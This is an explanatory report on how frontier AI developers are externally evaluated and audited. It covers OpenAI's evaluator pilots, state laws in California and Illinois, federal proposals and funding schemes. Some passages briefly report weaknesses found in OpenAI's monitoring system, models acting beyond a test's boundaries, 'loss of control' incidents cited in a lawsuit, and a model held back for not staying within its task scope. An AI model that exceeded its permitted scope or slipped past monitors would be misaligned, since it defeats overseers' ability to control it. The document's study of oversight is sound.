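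- Goodfire, a research company, will use tools that analyse a model's internal workings to help OpenAI monitor and fix its training.

Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's than an auditor's. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down.

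OpenAI chose all four evaluators. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, the company must also approve each member of the evaluator's team in many cases. OpenAI therefore has more control over its auditors than a factory had in Gujarat's reformed system, where the regulator assigned auditors at random.

Apollo will see relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, trade secrets or technical difficulty, though it has promised not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though UA.News reports that Apollo can suggest names. Apollo must send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará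 investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

An ordinary OpenAI researcher has much more freedom than the evaluators. Thezvi notes that the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That check is one of the main jobs Anthropic describes for an embedded evaluator. By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, the pilots go beyond AAL-1 in some of the private information they use, but are too narrow to provide the company-wide review that AAL-2 requires.

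METR has more freedom, since it can set its own priorities and decide how to search for problems, but only in the training run that OpenAI selected. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR had said in October that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

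The terms on publication are better than those of the summer pilot. They still let a company withhold evidence, but make it hard to do so without readers knowing. Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only after confirming it independently or getting a formal statement from OpenAI, and it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to provide one.

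Transluce has agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders know least about these models, and customers cannot test them.

METR recently reviewed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The review covered only whether the model could speed up AI research. METR warned that it hadn't assessed whether the model follows its intended goals and limits, so a good result would not mean the model was safe in general.

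All these arrangements are short. Apollo's team has four months and Transluce's first project lasts six weeks, while a member of Meta's Oversight Board serves for three years. The contract extracts that OpenAI published in 2025 include no rule on when it can end an assessment early. With projects this short, OpenAI rarely needs one, because it can let an evaluator it dislikes finish and then not hire that evaluator again.

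### Why developers want to keep control

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders can see. An AI model is a computer file, and someone who copied it could run it without its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts for a project that Google supported. They list seven security risks of outside access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities by someone without a copy
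- tampering with the model
- discovery of ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of confidential data
- theft of an evaluator's login details
- access that continues after the evaluation has ended

The risk depends on the kind of access, since an evaluator who can only send questions to a model can do much less damage than one who can copy its internal files. Hurel and colleagues therefore match six types of access to these risks and propose security measures for each, such as time limits and giving evaluators only the data they need. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the evaluators had an escort and used company devices that never left the building.

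Outside testers can also cause accidents. According to OpenAI (2026), two of its testing partners reported incidents in August 2026 in which models had acted beyond the boundaries of a test. The testers' settings and controls had contributed to the incidents. OpenAI's own test environment had failed at Hugging Face, so developers can't claim that in-house testing would be safe.

Companies also worry that evaluators will take their secrets to competitors. This worry has some basis because a few evaluators work with several rival developers and hire from the same small pool of researchers. Accounting firms work for competing companies too, but a leaked training method could be worth far more to a rival than most companies' unpublished accounts.

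Finally, testing takes time. A developer that holds back a finished model for twenty business days, or four weeks, may lose customers if a competitor releases one in the meantime. The delay also keeps a useful product from the public, just as a slow ethics board can delay a good medical trial. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay because they can begin during training, which leaves less to do before release.

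These arguments justify company devices, security checks and the removal of dangerous technical details from public reports. They are much weaker reasons to let a company choose which employees an evaluator can interview, since employees who aren't on the company's list can answer questions in the same secure room. A third party that both sides trust, rather than the company, could make the final decision on what to remove from a report, much as HEI arranged for outsiders to analyse Harvard's confidential data and then published their findings.

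### What happens after an evaluator finds a fault

None of these evaluators can stop a release or impose a fine. The developer decides whether to fix a problem, and the evaluator can at most criticise it in public, within the limits of the contract. But a candid report could provide evidence for a government lawsuit against the developer, which gives developers another reason to want control over what evaluators publish. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

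Outside findings have led to some changes. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it fine-tuned the model to test how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It asked outside experts to review this work over several weeks. Their advice improved the test's final fine-tuning process, which is useful because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

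Government testers have found problems as well. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* describes how work with the American and British institutes in 2025 helped the company strengthen its safeguards. In a third example, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the company's monitoring system.

Releases that a developer stopped because of an outside evaluator are harder to find. OpenAI held back its next Astra model in the autumn of 2026 because the model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks, but OpenAI discovered this in its own tests. Outside evaluators may have influenced other releases in private, but confidential contracts make it hard to know how often. They also hide any warnings that a developer ignored.

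Most of the evidence for these improvements comes from the developers, who have an interest in showing that their cooperation works. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. INPO's teams, by contrast, return to reactors to check whether the owners have fixed earlier faults. The obvious time for METR to check OpenAI's fixes would be its second assessment of the monitoring system, if OpenAI agrees to include this.

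## Laws and proposals for licensed AI auditors

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California will approve AI auditors but won't require developers to use them. In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House promising to work with outside auditors, but they didn't agree on how to choose them. All three arrangements let a developer pick its own auditor and pay it directly, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform there.

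Most American proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Some reformers want a common fund to hire these bodies, so that developers can't choose them. Others would rather rely on insurers or government staff.

### California's two laws

California's governor approved two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by the start of 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an IVO (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must describe their qualifications and methods, and the agency will consider their technical expertise and how they manage conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending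 or removing an IVO, for example over false statements in an audit report or lapses in cybersecurity.

Developers don't have to use an IVO, but doing so may help them in court. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding, but the law doesn't require it to publish its findings about any company.

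An earlier version of SB 813 would have covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks on whether an AI system complied with state law, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law defines an audit more narrowly, as an assessment of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone selling the audits it covers must register and pay a yearly fee. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must turn down work if a financial or business relationship is likely to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an offender from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

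Auditors may not look for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have stopped them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule. An auditor can therefore start negotiating for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends, and the KPMG leak shows why that is a risk.

The agency estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. That fee would be trivial for Accenture but could keep a small non-profit out of the market.

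### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's law, SB 315, applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that they comply. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. California and New York also have laws on frontier AI, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

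Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act's definitions don't include "financial interest". Owning the developer's shares would presumably count, but it is less clear whether Accenture's business of helping other companies adopt Claude would stop it from auditing Anthropic.

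The auditor has a right to see everything reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes. This is a big improvement on the contracts that AI evaluators have had to negotiate. But the developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These rules protect trade secrets, but they could leave the auditor with few working papers, which PCAOB inspectors rely on to judge whether an accountant did a proper job.

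Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions and must explain them where it can. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. State officials can ask to see the report, but their copy may have the same redactions.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft. Members of the public can't sue under the Act. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $3 million in about half an hour, so the fines alone won't deter the largest developers. The published report may deter them more, since it would give the attorney general, customers and journalists evidence if a company had broken its own plan.

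The Act lists subjects that the plan must cover, such as cybersecurity and the use of models inside the company, but the developer decides what to promise about each one, which weakens the audit's standard. An auditor can easily catch a company that breaks a promise to stop training when a model reaches a certain level of skill, but it is much harder to catch one that promised only to "consider appropriate measures". Compulsory audits could therefore encourage vaguer promises, although the plan is public and critics can point out how little the company has promised.

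Illinois also has no official body that licenses auditors, inspects their work or disqualifies bad ones, although the Act requires "demonstrated competence". California plans to approve auditors but, unlike Illinois, doesn't require anyone to hire them. A developer in Illinois could choose an IVO that California has approved, though perhaps not for its first audit, because California has until the day Illinois's audit rule takes effect to decide how IVOs can apply.

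### Pilots and studies in other states

Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection will run a pilot programme and may approve up to five organisations to verify that companies comply with state laws on AI and data privacy. The Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy will evaluate the pilot and recommend what to do next, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Taking part is voluntary, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it.

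The official evaluation is the most useful part of the scheme, because no other state has arranged to find out whether its auditors are effective. But five organisations and a group of volunteer companies won't provide much evidence. Companies that expect to pass are more likely to volunteer, so a high pass rate would not show that verification had improved anyone's conduct. To learn more, the state could send a second auditor to some of the same companies.

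Virginia has ordered a study of whether independent verification organisations (IVOs) would be useful. A bill in Ohio would let the attorney general license IVOs and revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

| Measure | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What becomes public | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | Usually the company | The state's criteria for IVOs | An IVO can lose its designation |
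| California AB 1405 | Whoever orders the audit | Whoever orders the audit; auditors pay to register | Details of registered auditors | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Connecticut's pilot | Typically the company | Typically the company | An evaluation of the pilot | No penalty for staying out |
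| White House accord | The company | Not specified | Nothing required | No penalty |
| FRONTIER AI Act and its earlier draft | Typically the developer, from licensed IVOs | Typically the developer | Reports go to federal overseers | Not yet law |

### The White House accord and the federal bills

Donald Trump signed the one-page accord of 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It describes four layers of control, according to National Law Review. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors makes sure the company fixes any problems.

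The committee could be valuable because it gives the auditor someone to talk to who doesn't run the product. INPO's teams likewise take their findings to the chief executive rather than the plant manager. But the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, or specify what the auditor may see or what the committee must do about a serious fault. A company could hire a friendly consultant for a week, keep the report secret and still claim to have kept its promise. The accord does say it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

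Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in the US House in July 2026. It would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Department of Commerce. The bill had not passed as of October, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The draft also called for two audits a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that works on AI testing, would have licensed the auditors. The draft would have overridden some state laws on AI and protected IVOs from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. A small auditor might refuse the work without some protection, since one lawsuit could bankrupt it. But under this rule nobody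 could sue an auditor that had carelessly passed a dangerous model.

Supporters of the bills disagree about what an IVO would examine. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article by someone who helped develop the IVO model at the non-profit Fathom, compares the work to crash-testing the product, not checking whether a company kept its word. The Institute for Law & AI describes the auditors in the FRONTIER AI Act as examining how developers manage risk. This kind of product testing would avoid the problem of vague promises in Illinois, but there is no agreed test yet for most of the risks that worry legislators.

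An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the bill by comparing AI companies with Boeing, which doesn't decide alone whether its aircraft may fly, and with drug companies, which don't approve their own medicines. Government agencies make the final decisions in both cases, so these comparisons support a stronger law than the bill. The article's third example, company accounts, is closer to the bill because the audited company hires a private auditor.

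Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe, such as a biological or cyber attack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They object that such a threshold ignores AI's more common harms. For example, a model that may need no audit when it helps to write emails might need one when an employer uses it to reject job applicants. A narrow law would be easier to pass and would let scarce auditors concentrate on the worst risks, but it would rarely be used.

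### The European Union's code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers comply with the AI Act. It sets out when they need an independent assessment (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Developers appoint the evaluators themselves, and the results go to the EU's AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act is binding and carries fines.

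The EU has a public authority with an interest in the evaluation results, which the White House accord lacks. Like Illinois, the EU has a gap in how developers find and pay their evaluators.

### Paying assessors from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Their inspiration comes from Germany, where a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed a worker. More than 20 businessmen then founded an association to inspect boilers, the first of the technical inspection bodies now known as TÜV.

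Each company would contribute 0.05 per cent of what it invests in general-purpose AI. When Koivula and Tlaie made the calculation, the leading companies were each investing between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would have paid between about $10 million and $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period, so that neither side became too comfortable with the other.

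The contributions would grow with the industry, but a company could reduce its own by arguing that a new data centre was for ordinary computing. The larger problem is that the plan depends on goodwill. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should start the fund. A company that disliked an assessment could stop paying, just as a clothing brand can leave the International Accord.

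Kalkar and colleagues propose making the payments compulsory and setting up two separately governed institutions. A designation body would approve the auditors and inspect their work, while a fund administrator would collect the money and assign the audits. Developers and auditors would have no say in governing the fund.

### One payment from developer to auditor

Suppose a developer owes the fund $10 million a year. The sums in this example are invented, but the steps follow the plan by Kalkar and colleagues.

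1. The developer pays the $10 million in advance. A sliding scale sets the fee according to how much work its models are likely to need, so a company that often releases complicated new models pays more.
2. The administrator divides the money among five accounts. It puts $7 million into ordinary assessments and $1.5 million into a reserve for repeat tests and emergencies. The rest goes to better testing methods and new auditors ($500,000), public reporting ($250,000) and running costs ($750,000).
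3. The developer has a new model to assess. Several IVOs bid for the job, each with a plan that explains what it will test, how it will test it and what evidence it needs.
4. A committee rejects any plan that isn't good enough, and compares prices only among the rest. It chooses an IVO that has asked for $2 million. The developer can object if it can document a conflict of interest or a missing skill, but it can't name a replacement.
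5. The IVO receives $600,000 when it has collected its data, $600,000 when it hands over evidence that others can inspect, and $800,000 when it delivers its final assessment. The administrator never sees the findings, so it can't reward or punish them.
6. If the developer disputes the findings, the administrator uses the reserve to pay a different IVO to examine them.

The designation body then checks a random sample of assessments, the most important ones, and any that have drawn credible complaints. It can make an IVO redo poor work at its own expense, stop giving it new jobs, or withdraw its approval.

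The plan copies several parts of the Gujarat reform, including the central pool and the repeat tests, but not random assignment, because AI auditors differ much more in skill than people who measure soot. The committee therefore has a lot of power, and an IVO that wants more work has a reason to please it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest rotating jobs among the IVOs that qualify, which would help if there were enough of them.

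An IVO earns its full fee if it uses certified staff and follows its plan. This protects it from a developer that dislikes the result, but an IVO can also be paid in full for following a weak plan. The quality of the work therefore depends on the committee that accepts the plan and on the designation body's later checks.

A compulsory fund would still be vulnerable to government budget cuts. Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve its budget, as the SEC does for the PCAOB, and the SEC recently cut that budget. Most of the institutions in the plan don't exist yet. Two of the organisations that Kalkar and colleagues work for, the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence, work on AI evaluation and could gain from a well-funded market for it.

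### A supervisor that can say no

A developer may ignore even a well-paid, independent auditor. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that although developers can build AI and evaluators can check it, nobody outside the companies can stop it. They propose an outside supervisor with the authority to halt a project, funded by a levy with two years' money committed in advance.

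If the supervisor cost $50 million a year, it would have two years of funding, or $100 million, already committed when it made an unwelcome decision. Even if the industry persuaded politicians to end the levy the next day, the supervisor would have two years to defend itself and publish its evidence. This arrangement is much cheaper than the $680 million needed to fund the same body for 20 years, but it also gives much weaker protection, because two years is a short time and the money doesn't help if the government can dismiss the supervisor's members.

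Rosenbacke and colleagues propose introducing all this in stages. Developers would first publish who can stop a project, how long they have had that power, whether anyone has ever used or tested it, and how many decisions changed after someone objected. A contract with an outside supervisor would come next, and then a law. The first stage is easy enough for one company to take on alone, but the process could stop there because a company that publishes an embarrassing answer has no obligation to improve it.

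The choice of supervisor would matter far more if the supervisor could stop projects, because companies would gain a great deal from controlling someone who can delay a rival's product. They have little reason to capture an adviser they can ignore. The supervisor could also hold back a useful system by mistake.

### Private regulators that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, would give private bodies more responsibility than an auditor normally has. Under her proposal for "regulatory markets", the government sets the level of safety and licenses private regulators to achieve it, and every developer must buy oversight from one of them. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, summarises the reasoning. Legislators understand AI less well than the companies do, and a detailed rule can be out of date soon after they pass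 it. A private regulator can hire specialists and change its tests in weeks, and it has to keep improving to keep its clients.

Fathom promotes a voluntary version, in which companies undergo verification to clarify their legal position and give customers a reason to trust them. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom stresses that the company, the tester and the body that sets the standards would all be separate.

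Developers can choose among the private regulators, and LawAI argues that the regulators will compete by being lenient. In Hadfield's plan, the government guards against this by holding them accountable for results, and it could take away the licence of one whose standards fell. That would work for a common harm, such as AI systems giving customers wrong information about their bills, because officials could count the complaints. It works much less well for catastrophes, because a lenient regulator and a strict one could both go ten years without a disaster, and the government would not know which licence to withdraw. Officials would have to test the regulators' work directly, which would require much of the expertise they were relying on the regulators to provide.

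### Legal protection in return for oversight

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposes a voluntary system he calls "private governance", which would give developers an incentive to accept oversight from a private body authorised by the government. If the body confirmed that a developer had met a high standard of care, the developer would get protection from lawsuits over what its users do with the model.

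A developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and at present it may not know what a court would expect of it. Under Ball's scheme, it would know in advance. The scheme would also give a careful company an advantage over a careless rival, whereas an ordinary voluntary audit costs money and may only reveal problems. The government would authorise and supervise the private bodies, an arrangement Ball compares to bank supervision.

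The first version of SB 813 followed this approach. If a state-approved body had certified a model, a court hearing a lawsuit over injury or property damage would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators removed the presumption, so a certificate is now only one piece of evidence among others.

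Caution about Ball's plan was justified. The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to look for dangers that an auditor has missed. Under the plan, a lenient auditor becomes more attractive because it sells legal protection as well as a good report. The injured person bears the loss from a bad audit, despite having no part in choosing the auditor. The scheme is also voluntary, so a reckless developer could stay outside it and face lawsuits without the legal protection.

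### Insurers instead of hired auditors

LawAI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead of hiring auditors. The insurer would have to pay for accidents, so it would lose money if it ignored a danger. It would decide how to inspect the developer, and could charge a higher premium for a risky project or refuse to cover it. Nuclear insurers already use INPO's evaluations in a similar way.

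In a separate article, LawAI compares this with fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but gets no reward for protecting them. A company that insures the whole street benefits from the protection of every house, so it has a stronger reason than any one owner to pay for fire safety. An insurer that covered several AI developers would have a similar reason to share what it learned from an accident at one developer with the others.

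The argument holds for losses that an insurer can afford, but it is weaker for the worst accidents, which are the most likely to exceed a policy's limit. Suppose that a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that costs $2 billion. The expected loss is $20 million a year. An inspection programme that halved the risk for $8 million would save $10 million, so an insurer that had to pay the whole loss would gain by running it. If the policy paid out no more than $500 million, the insurer would save only $2.5 million, which is less than the programme costs.

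Insurers don't seem eager to take on the job either. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. They lack figures on how often AI accidents happen and what they cost, and a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. CSIS recommends a national database of incidents and a government scheme, modelled on the American law for nuclear accidents, to cover catastrophic losses. It also wants governments to license independent verification organisations (IVOs), so it regards insurers and auditors as partners rather than alternatives. But insurers would have less reason to prevent the largest losses if the government covered them.

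A related proposal would make developers share the cost of one another's disasters. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that companies would then monitor their rivals and might form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Reactor owners set up INPO for a similar reason. AI developers would probably find it harder to let rivals inspect them, because they compete much more directly than reactor owners do and guard their training methods.

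With insurance, the state would license the insurers, and each insurer would hire, supervise and dismiss its own inspectors. A developer could still look for a more lenient insurer, but that insurer would lose its own money if something went wrong. This gives it a stronger reason to be careful than an auditor who has already collected the fee when the accident happens. That reason is weaker if the insurer expects to go bankrupt in a catastrophe anyway, or if the managers who set the premiums will have left by then.

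### Assessment by the government itself

A government could employ the assessors, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute, and give them a legal right to enter the companies. These assessors would not depend on the companies for business. They could also report their findings directly to officials with the power to block a release, and handle secrets about weapons that a government might not want to share with a private firm. Stein and colleagues, who studied nine industries, favor public auditors, or at least publicly appointed ones, where the stakes and the need for secrecy are high.

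The agency's head would appoint these assessors, so they wouldn't need a license. A legislature, a court or a public auditor such as the GAO could review their work. But the government could dismiss them for political reasons. Changes at the PCAOB after the 2020 and 2024 elections show how quickly an overseer's leadership can turn over. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that governments depend on AI companies for their own operations, and sometimes for investment and taxes, so they aren't always neutral.

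A government agency that can't match developers' salaries may end up with inspectors who don't understand what they are inspecting, or who hope to be hired by the company they inspect. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to keep even the body that approves auditors outside government, to protect it from salary caps and political changes.

Instead of doing all the work itself, a government could employ enough experts to choose private auditors, repeat a sample of their tests and dismiss the poor ones. A levy on developers would pay for all of this. The system would need far fewer officials than full public inspection, and developers could no longer choose their own auditors. However, the government could still appoint weak experts or ignore the auditors' findings.
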